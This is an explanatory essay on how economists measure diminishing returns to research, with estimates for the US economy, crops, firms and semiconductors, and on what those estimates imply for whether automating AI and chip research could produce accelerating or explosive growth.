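# Diminishing Returns to Research in the Economy, Software and Semiconductors, and Why Automating Chip Research Could Matter Most

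## How economists measure whether research is getting harder

Diminishing returns to research are the tendency of a field to need more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. Economists have found them in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, though their strength varies widely. This variation matters for where artificial intelligence (AI), which now does some research, would have the largest effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model in which better technology in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds further research. Growth in the model keeps speeding up if these two feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns, so the field where AI would have the largest effect depends heavily on how sharply returns diminish in each one.

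### The law of motion

The equation behind models of this kind comes from the American economist Charles Jones. In the growth theory of the early 1990s, progress was proportional to the number of researchers, so that a country with twice as many of them would grow twice as fast for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. He changed the equation so that progress can get harder as technology advances. In today's usual notation his law of motion is:

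growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology and θ is a constant that sets the scale. E is the amount of research effort in the field, which economists usually measure as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Jones meant the law to describe a whole economy, where A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined labour and capital. Economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computing hardware. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways of fitting the law to data.

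The diminishing-returns parameter β describes how sharply research productivity, the growth rate divided by the research effort, falls as the technology improves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the economists' image of fishing out a pond, in which the easy ideas are caught first. Each doubling of the technology level, A, divides the growth rate from a given effort by 2^β. At β = 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once the technology has doubled, while at β = 0 they produce as much as before, which was the older theory's assumption.

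Crowding is a separate effect that acts immediately. When a field doubles its staff overnight, some of the new people duplicate what others are already doing, or "step on their toes". The crowding parameter λ measures how much progress increases with effort despite this duplication. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, while at λ = 0.5 it increases progress by only 41%. Both λ and β are elasticities, meaning that they give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With β = 2, a 1% improvement in technology makes research about 2% less productive.

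The two parameters combine into one number when growth is balanced, that is, when technology and effort both grow at constant percentage rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, and E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort. They cancel only if

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

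and therefore the technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Take a field whose research effort grows by 4% a year:

| Returns to research (r) | Yearly growth of the technology | Effort needed to keep that pace once the technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | about 1.3% | 8.7 times as much |
| 1 | 4% | 2 times as much |
| 5 | 20% | 1.15 times as much |

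The top row is close to a leading estimate for the United States economy, and the bottom row is close to an estimate for semiconductors. At 1.3% a year, a technology takes about 54 years to double, and at 20% it takes less than four. The last column also follows from the law of motion. To hold the growth rate steady while A doubles, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r).

If effort stops growing, the technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth, which supplies the additional researchers, rather than on the number of researchers. A one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress, but the speed-up fades over decades. It leaves the technology permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^r, which is 1.25 at r = 0.32 and 32 at r = 5.

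### Getting r from data

In balanced growth, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so those two rates are enough for a rough estimate, without knowing β or λ. This shortcut is less reliable when effort has changed unevenly. For one chess program, Erdil and colleagues got a value of r almost three times as high from the shortcut as from a full statistical fit.

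Estimating β and λ separately is much harder. If technology and effort have both grown exponentially, every pair of values with the right ratio fits the data equally well. In US data for 1948 to 2014, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculated that, with that correlation, 67 yearly observations provide about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent observations. Economists therefore often assume λ = 1 and report the corresponding β. This assumption makes little difference to long-run growth, because r alone determines the long-run outcome. It does affect how strongly progress responds in the first years after a jump in effort, such as the arrival of AI researchers.

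Measuring effort is another weak point, because someone has to decide whose research counts. In a young field, a narrow count, such as the people working on the leading chess programs, starts from a small base and rises quickly, which makes r look low. Counting everyone who works on game-playing software gives a slower rise and a higher r. Economists can also miss some of the effort, for example by counting researchers but not the computing power their experiments use. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) supplied many of the standard estimates, wanted to include the falling price of light but did not know how to build a series for all the relevant research, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Dividing spending by wages accounts for the part of a bigger budget that goes into higher pay, but it does not show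 whether the last researcher hired is as good as the average one.

### When AI does all the research

So far the equation has treated research effort as set from outside, but when a field improves something that AI runs on, its progress also increases its research effort. AI labour, the work that AI systems can do, is roughly the amount of computing hardware times the efficiency of the software. A field that makes AI software more efficient therefore increases the AI labour available for its own research. Better chips do the same, since they run more AI researchers for the same money. Ord points out that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, around 2000, had already included this feedback in models of Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips.

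Suppose AI does all the research in such a field and everything else stays fixed, including the budget for hardware. Effort is then proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × A^λ = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of the technology doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides progress by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than one. If r is exactly one, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is below one, growth slows down, even though no human bottleneck remains in the research.

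Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. Let λ be 1 and let the first doubling take a year. With β = 2, so that r is 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. With β = 0.5, so that r is 2, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. In this second case, infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. Economists call this explosive growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real technology to do so. The usual interpretation is that the curve may describe part of the process well, perhaps through a very large improvement, before some limit that the equation leaves out takes over.

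Other researchers derive the same threshold in different ways. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up the elasticities along every path by which better AI leads to further improvements. Growth accelerates when the total exceeds one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is below one, the effect of an improvement weakens with each cycle. Both papers allow the parameters to change over time, so a field could cross the threshold and later fall back below it if the remaining problems turn out to be harder.

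This bears on one of the oldest arguments about AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But machines could design better machines whatever the value of r. In the fully automated model, the technology improves without limit even when r is 0.5 and may well far surpass human ability, but its progress keeps slowing. Good also needed a reason to think that each generation of machines would find the next one easy enough to design. He thought it fairly probable that, if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one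 would cost only twice as much, but this guess about the price of a machine doesn't settle how quickly research gets harder.

Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good. They also tried to work out which side of the line AI research is on now, while people still do part of the work. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself only if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, the figure has been around 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they see evidence that the figure has been increasing lately.

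### What the technology is measured in

Setting effort proportional to A assumes that better AI means more AI researchers, not more capable ones. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of a researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth and objects that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT language models. That seems implausible, and to the extent that it is, the model overstates what a larger AI workforce can achieve. Ord sees an error in the other direction, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. They would presumably do so whenever that was more productive, so a model that allows only efficiency gains is something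 of a lower bound. Nobody has a good enough measure of intelligence to say which error is larger.

Even where the technology is easy to measure, r depends on the unit. Chess players rate strength in Elo points, and a program that gains the same number of points every year shows a falling percentage growth rate. Erdil and colleagues instead asked how much computing each gain in rating would save. By their conversion, about 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency, so the same yearly gain in points becomes exponential growth in efficiency. They advise choosing a unit in which exponentially growing effort eventually leads to exponentially growing technology. This rule excludes some units but still allows many, since the square root of an exponential is also exponential.

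The estimate of r for chips depends on how output is measured. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip grows by 20% a year while research effort grows by 4%, which gives an r of 5. If the chip's performance rises only as the square root of its transistor count, performance grows by about 10% a year. Measuring output by performance then gives an r of 2.5, even though the chips and the research behind them are the same. In the law of motion, this change of unit doubles β, so ideas seem to get harder to find twice as fast.

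The threshold of one applies when r is measured in a unit proportional to AI labour. If the work AI can do on a chip is proportional to the chip's performance, the threshold is one for r measured in performance but two for r measured in transistors, because doubling the transistor count then enlarges the AI workforce by only 41%. An r of 5 for transistors would be well above two, but an r of 1.5 would fall short, even though it might at first seem to suggest explosive growth.

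## Returns to research in the economy as a whole

The standard estimate of r for a whole economy comes from the United States. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treated the US economy as a single field and compared its research effort with its progress since the 1930s. They measured progress by average TFP growth in each decade, and effort by investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts. This investment is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of such workers the money could have hired.

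Effort measured this way rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP growth would also have risen 23-fold. Instead, TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that decline comes from the rise in effort, and only a small part from the well-known slowdown in TFP growth. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace. The only interruption came in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered and research productivity rose slightly.

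Bloom and colleagues calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, which gave a β of 3.4 in the 2017 version of their paper. The estimate in the final version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is 3.1. They assume that λ is one, so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. The shortcut of dividing TFP growth by effort growth gives a similar r, 0.35.

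### Crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues also studied narrower fields, where it is easier to match research to its results. For crops, they measured growth in yield per acre. The narrow count in the table includes only research on breeding and genetic engineering, and the broad count adds research on protecting and maintaining crops. For publicly traded firms, they compared each firm's R&D with the growth of its sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. The table gives the 2017 values, with r calculated as 1/β.

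| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Corn, narrow count, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, broad count | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, narrow count | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, broad count | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Wheat, narrow count | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, broad count | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
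| Cotton, narrow count | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, broad count | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| Firms, sales, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Semiconductors have the lowest positive β in the study, 0.2. Cotton has the only negative β, but its sign depends on which research is counted as effort. Ideas for raising cotton yields got easier to find over the 40 years on the broad count but harder on the narrow one.

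Research productivity fell in about 88% of the 469 firms with three decades of sales data, which is good evidence that the decline is widespread. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm's output measure shrank, but research productivity still fell by about 10% a year when they put those firms back in with a growth rate of 1%. The firm data are weak evidence, however, that r for technology is close to one. Research productivity fell about twice as fast in these firms as in the whole economy, yet their β is much lower, because β compares the decline with the growth of the output measure, and sales in this sample grew by about 10% a year. A firm can increase its sales without any advance in technology, by opening in another country or taking customers from a competitor.

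Medical research has no β because calculating one requires a percentage growth rate for the technology. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress by the number of new drugs and by reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Turning years of life saved into a percentage requires a starting level, and there is no natural choice. Life expectancy at birth and remaining life expectancy at 60 would give very different percentages for the same improvement. Research productivity can be calculated without a starting level, and it fell by 3.5% a year for new drugs and by 10.1% a year for breast cancer with clinical trials as the measure of effort. For some cancers it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field can get easier to find for a while.

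### New products and other influences on TFP

In the late 1990s several growth theorists argued that the aggregate figures could be misleading. A larger economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Aggregate research productivity then falls, even though a team working on a given product achieves as much as before. This would matter a great deal for AI, because concentrating many AI researchers on one product would avoid the problem.

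The crop results count against this explanation, because corn is a single product and its research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. Bloom and colleagues use the aggregate data to answer the reverse argument, that every product runs into diminishing returns but new products keep growth going. If all growth came from inventing new products, and inventing them were not getting harder, a constant number of researchers would be enough for steady TFP growth, but the United States has needed 23 times as many. They concede that the whole increase in research could have gone into improving existing products, while the number of people inventing new ones stayed the same. They think this is unlikely, since no growth model they know of produces that result with a growing population.

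TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, and it can lag behind technology because of regulation or weak competition. The United States also uses ideas from abroad, while the effort series counts only domestic spending. These problems could change r considerably. If only 1 percentage point of the 1.5% yearly growth came from research, the shortcut would give an r of 0.23 instead of 0.35. If research contributed 2% and other forces held growth back by half a point, r would be 0.47. But for r to reach one, research would have to have contributed 4.3% a year, almost three times the actual growth. Mismeasured TFP is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

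### Whether researchers have become less able

Research effort could also have risen by less than the data suggest. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that researchers grew from 0.6% of the US labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already in research, later recruits were weaker on average, and part of the decline in research productivity is due to less able researchers rather than harder ideas.

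Bloom and colleagues thought that measuring research by spending dealt with this, because a less able researcher earns less and so adds less to the total. Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing by average pay undoes the correction. Suppose a laboratory employs one researcher for $100,000 and adds a second who is half as able and earns half as much. Spending rises by 50%, which is the true increase in research ability. But average pay falls to $75,000, and dividing $150,000 by $75,000 gives two, the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues divided by the pay of all male graduates, which has a similar problem if the expansion of college brought in less able students. They acknowledged this weakness and got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

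There is no direct record of researchers' ability, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who are close to choosing other work are less able than average. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college, which would be expected if many of the new graduates were less able. Their model reproduces both patterns and implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) updated the estimate to a 52.6% decline by 2021.

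A 49% decline in researchers' ability over 57 years takes about 1.2 percentage points a year off the growth of research effort. Ekerdt and Wu measure effort by the number of researchers, which grows by 2.6% a year. With TFP growth of 1.5%, β is about 1.7 before correcting for the decline and 0.93 after, so r rises from 0.58 to 1.08. That would put r for the whole economy slightly above one, but the result depends on using a head count, which leaves out the equipment and materials that laboratories buy. The spending series of Bloom and colleagues includes them, and its measure of effort grew by 4.3% a year. Taking the same 1.2 points off that growth raises r only from 0.35 to about 0.48. This adjustment is rough because the two studies cover different periods, but it suggests that declining ability explains a substantial part of the diminishing returns, but not most of them.

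The 49% figure is uncertain because it assumes that the whole increase in the inequality of graduates' earnings comes from differences in ability. If employers also began to pay their best people relatively more, ability fell by less. Patent records are consistent with a decline in ability. After adjusting for the year of the patent, Ekerdt and Wu found that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations than the 1980s cohort. They point out that this could have another cause. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can contribute, so experience may bring smaller gains than it used to. In that case, the patents would be evidence that ideas really are getting harder to find.

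Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so expanding an AI workforce does not lower its average ability in the way that expanding college may have lowered the average ability of human researchers. An estimate of r that corrects for the decline in human ability is therefore a better guide to what additional AI researchers could achieve, although the correction is too uncertain to settle on one number.

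### Ideas or growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Bloom and colleagues observed research and growth but not ideas, and assumed that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. But more research could fail to speed up growth either because researchers are finding fewer ideas or because the ideas are adding less to growth. Fort and colleagues also object that β can fit any data, because one can choose a new value for each period and sector, while the theory treats it as fixed.

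They tested the two steps separately with US Census records on private firms from 1977 to 2021, using patents to measure ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about 50%. Among firms listed on the stock market, they fell, so earlier studies that relied on listed firms were misleading. Patents also became more responsive to R&D. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10% went on to get about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it got almost 5% more.

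For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's patents with the growth of its sales per worker. The relationship was positive and did not weaken over time. The part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents declined, especially after 2002. They do not identify the cause, which could be changes in regulation or competition, or a decline in the benefit that firms get from each other's ideas.

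Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a related conclusion for manufacturing. They find that a firm's R&D now raises its output more than it used to, but its rivals' research has also become more effective. New products therefore become obsolete sooner, and a firm's research contributes to its productivity for a shorter time. Their data run from 1976 to 2018, a period when measured aggregate productivity growth was stagnating.

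The original study contains a good reply. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they write that a more accurate title for the paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By that definition, a patent that adds less to growth than earlier patents did is a smaller idea. The two sides then agree that growth per unit of research has fallen but disagree about why.

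Patents are also a doubtful measure of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and the rules for granting patents change. Fort and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with citations and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures ended the period higher per dollar of R&D. Fort and colleagues adjust R&D for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjusted it for wages. Skilled wages have generally risen faster than prices, so this choice probably works against Fort and colleagues' own conclusion. But after they accounted for each firm's R&D spending, the average number of patents granted per firm declined over time, which counts against their conclusion. Only two of their 18 combinations of measures showed a clear decline like this, though this one uses the most conventional measures of research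 and ideas.

The dispute affects how to interpret an r of 0.32. If regulation or weak competition has held growth back, discovery is easier than 0.32 suggests, but new ideas from AI would meet the same obstacles on their way into the economy. The figure would therefore remain a reasonable guide to how much TFP growth additional research brings. Such obstacles distort estimates of how hard discovery is less in fields where economists can measure the technology directly, for example by counting the transistors on a chip.

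The aggregate figure already includes chips and software. Better computers raise TFP, and chip companies' research and investment in software both count towards research effort. So 0.32 is an average over very different fields, and a model that uses it for general technology while giving chips and software their own values counts some of the same progress twice. It isn't clear whether r for the rest of the economy is higher or lower than 0.32, because removing chips would take out some very fast TFP growth but also the field where, according to Bloom and colleagues, research effort has grown fastest.

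## Returns to research in semiconductors

The low β that Bloom and colleagues found for semiconductors is based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electronic switches, and a chip with more of them can do more calculations at once or store more data. The doubling has been very regular since 1971, so Bloom and colleagues treat progress as a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously. This is equivalent to 41% growth from one year to the next, which is the number to compare with most published growth rates for chips.

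To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, then divided the total by the wages of skilled workers, as they did for the whole economy. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so they used patents to estimate how much of these companies' research went to semiconductors. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Because progress did not speed up, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years.

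Dividing 6.8% by 35% gives a β of about 0.2, so r is about 5 when λ is 1. The value of r does not change if we assume more crowding, which means a lower λ. With a λ of 0.75, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. That lowers β to about 0.15, and dividing 0.75 by 0.15 again gives an r of 5.

### Why research productivity fell so fast

Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the US economy, where it fell by a little over 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues call this a puzzle. β measures diminishing returns by comparing the decline in research productivity with the progress made over the same period. Chips progressed far more than the economy did, so the faster decline doesn't by itself imply stronger diminishing returns.

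Between 1971 and 2014 the transistor count doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Research productivity halved about four times, so each doubling of the transistor count made chip research about 13% less productive. By comparison, TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to double, and with a β of 3.1 that doubling makes research 88% less productive.

When growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, no matter how strong the diminishing returns are. A field with the same 6.8% growth in effort as chips but much stronger diminishing returns would have had the same decline in research productivity and much less progress.

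Chip companies kept increasing their research because demand for better chips kept growing. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a cycle in which cheaper and faster processors attract new kinds of buyers, whose spending pays for the next generation. They cite an estimate that information technology has accounted for more than a third of US labour productivity growth since 1974. With benefits that large, it could be worth paying for 18 times as much research to maintain the same rate of improvement.

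### Which research counts

The estimate of r depends on which research contributed to Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues repeated their measurement with five other definitions of effort, but they did not calculate r for them. The last column of the table gives these values of r, calculated by dividing 35% by the growth rate of effort.

| Research counted | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly growth of effort | r |
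|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

For the narrow count, Bloom and colleagues multiplied each company's research spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% to 8% between 1970 and 2010, so the narrow count leaves out most of Intel's later research. The broad count includes all research at specialised chip companies. The versions that put less weight on conglomerates also count only half the research spending of newer companies that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

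The narrow count may better match the number of transistors, since it concentrates on research that makes them smaller. But processor design also affects how much computation the transistors can do, and a patent on such a design may well belong to a different class. The broad count is probably more suitable for a model based on computation rather than the number of transistors, and it gives an r of 4.6.

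The figure for Intel is too low for the same reason as the figures based on narrow counts of chess programmers. Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and it later became the largest spender. Its research effort therefore grew much faster than the total effort behind Moore's law, most of which came from other companies in the early years.

Missing records could cause a similar error in the main estimate. Bloom and colleagues were careful to include early companies, such as Fairchild, that have since disappeared or changed their names, but they acknowledge that they may have missed more research in the early years than in later ones. If they missed half the research in 1971 and none in 2014, effort grew by about 5.2% a year and r is 6.7.

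### Research from outside the chip industry

Other errors make r look too high. Chips also improve because of research that chip companies neither do nor pay for, which economists call spillovers. For example, Bloom and colleagues note that an advance in another branch of materials science can lead to a better chip. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay published by the OECD, Kressel writes that government-funded university research was an important source of the industry's innovations.

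Bloom and colleagues do not consider spillovers a problem for their study. Outside help makes chip research look more productive than it is, so it cannot explain the decline they found. But spillovers inflate r, because the estimate includes progress that came from outside the chip companies. If a third of the 35% came from outside research, the industry's own research produced about 23% a year, and r falls from 5.1 to 3.4. If two-thirds came from outside, r is 1.7. Bloom and colleagues do not estimate the outside share.

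How much this correction matters for AI depends on which research AI speeds up. The uncorrected r is a reasonable guide if AI speeds up research in materials science and optics as well as at chip companies, because the contribution from outside then grows along with the industry's own. If AI speeds up only chip companies' research, ideas from other fields keep arriving at their old pace, and the lower value is more appropriate.

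A research budget pays for equipment and materials as well as people. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. It assumes that human mental work makes up 60% of these inputs, which gives an r of about 3 for that work alone. The lower value applies if the number of AI researchers grows while laboratories and test equipment stay the same.

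### From transistors to computation per dollar

The growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues uses hardware quality, meaning the amount of computation a given investment in chips buys. Transistor count measures this only indirectly, because it leaves out a chip's price and does not always rise in step with the chip's performance.

For most of the industry's history, the cost of a transistor fell about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip rose. Kressel writes that a single transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them now costs less than $3. The price per transistor has therefore fallen by a factor of more than 300 million even before adjusting for inflation, halving about every two years.

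Computation per dollar rose a little more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, compared several estimates of how long performance per dollar took to double. One estimate for ordinary processors was 2.3 years. For graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, the estimates were 2.3 years in a sample with data on 16-bit calculations and 2.95 years among the top models. With effort growing at 6.8% a year, a doubling time of 2.3 years gives an r of 4.4, and 2.95 years gives 3.5. These values are rough because the chip data and the effort data cover different years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports a higher value, about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of hardware research inputs. So for the historical period, switching to computation per dollar, the unit the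 growth model needs, lowers r by about a third at most.

For some chips, progress has since slowed sharply. Thompson and Spanuth cite official US statistics in which the performance per dollar of general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 but by less than 10% a year after 2008. Bloom and colleagues assumed constant progress, although part of this slowdown falls within the years they studied. They point out that a slowdown in Moore's law would only strengthen their conclusion that research productivity is falling. It would also lower r, to about 1.4 if progress is 10% a year and effort grows at 6.8%.

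Manufacturing has also become more expensive. At the start of the century 25 companies made cutting-edge chips, but by 2018 only three were still investing enough to keep up. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a new factory at $7 billion, and Kressel's more recent figure is over $10 billion. Kressel adds that the cost per transistor has started to rise in the most advanced chips, so they make economic sense only for buyers who need the highest performance.

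He also reports that industry sources expect transistor density to double over the next ten years, instead of every two, which would be growth of about 7% a year. If effort kept growing at 6.8%, r measured in density would be about one. The slowdown varies by component. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an online essay, SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, suddenly stopped shrinking, while DRAM, a computer's main memory, is still shrinking fairly steadily but much more slowly than before.

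### Progress in AI chips

AI chips have improved much faster than general-purpose processors. A general-purpose processor has to handle many kinds of calculation, which makes it slower at each one. AI chips do a narrower range of work, so their designers can use the chip's space to run many simple calculations in parallel.

Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated in November 2026, gives the same figure. The 2026 growth model uses an Epoch AI figure of 37%, near the bottom of that interval.

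Three years is a short period, and most of the improvement came in the second half. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. But a comparison over nine years also gives an average of 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

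Epoch AI used peak performance from specification sheets, and real performance can be quite different. The prices also include profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI priced Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, measured performance per dollar would rise without any new research.

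This measure also leaves out the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so replacing 16-bit operations with twice as many 8-bit ones does not count as progress. AI systems can often use shorter numbers with little loss of quality, which makes the same chip more useful. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit numbers and specialised circuits called tensor cores together make AI chips about ten times as fast as they are with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers can't be a lasting source of progress, because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching one. But progress does not depend on them entirely, since Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips on 16-bit calculations has grown by 36% a year, although this is per chip rather than per dollar.

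Part of the gain from specialisation may also be impossible to repeat. Thompson and Spanuth describe the move from a general-purpose to a specialised chip as a one-time jump in performance. Once designers have removed most of what AI does not need, they have to find improvements elsewhere, so the future r for AI chips may be lower than the historical one.

### An estimate from recent research spending

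Bloom and colleagues' data on research effort end in 2014, but trade publications provide enough figures for a rough update. Chip companies spent $58.9 billion on research and development in 2017, according to I-Connect007's *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017*. Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021) gives $68.4 billion for 2020 and a forecast of $89.3 billion for 2025. TechInsights' *Americas’ Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) gives Intel's 2023 spending as $16.0 billion, or 16% of the world total, which implies a total of about $100 billion, already above the forecast for 2025.

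Spending therefore grew by about 8.8% a year between 2017 and 2023. Assuming skilled pay rose by about 3.5% a year, research effort grew by about 5.3% a year, slower than the average of 6.8% between 1971 and 2014. The next table uses the 5.3% rate to calculate r for several measures of progress, with all growth rates converted to the continuous basis that Bloom and colleagues use.

| Measure of progress | Yearly growth | r with effort growing at 5.3% |
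|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2016–2025 | 40% | 7.6 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, figure in the 2026 growth model | 31% | 5.9 |
| Performance per dollar of general-purpose processors, after 2008 | under 10% | under 1.8 |
| Transistor density, industry expectation for the next ten years | 7% | 1.3 |

AI systems run mainly on AI chips, so the first two rows are closest to what the growth model needs. But they compare the fastest-improving chips with the research effort of the whole industry, which also makes memory and phone chips. As demand for AI grew, companies probably moved research from other products to AI chips, so the effort behind AI chips grew faster than the total. If that effort grew by 15% a year, for example, an improvement of 40% a year would give an r of only 2.7.

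TechSpot reports that Nvidia increased its research spending by 47% in 2024, to $12.5 billion, while the 20 largest chip companies together increased theirs by 17%. Counting only Nvidia would repeat the mistake of counting only Intel, because Nvidia depends on other companies to make its chips. TSMC, the largest of these manufacturers, increased its research spending by 8.8%.

The growth of effort was also uneven. Spending rose by about 5% a year from 2017 to 2020 and by almost 13% a year over the next three years. With pay rising 3.5% a year, effort grew by about 1.5% a year in the first period and 9% in the second. Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* attributes the slow growth of the 2010s partly to economic uncertainty and a wave of mergers. This unevenness makes these values of r less reliable, and new research takes years to show up in products. The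 trade figures may also leave out equipment makers, which Bloom and colleagues included.

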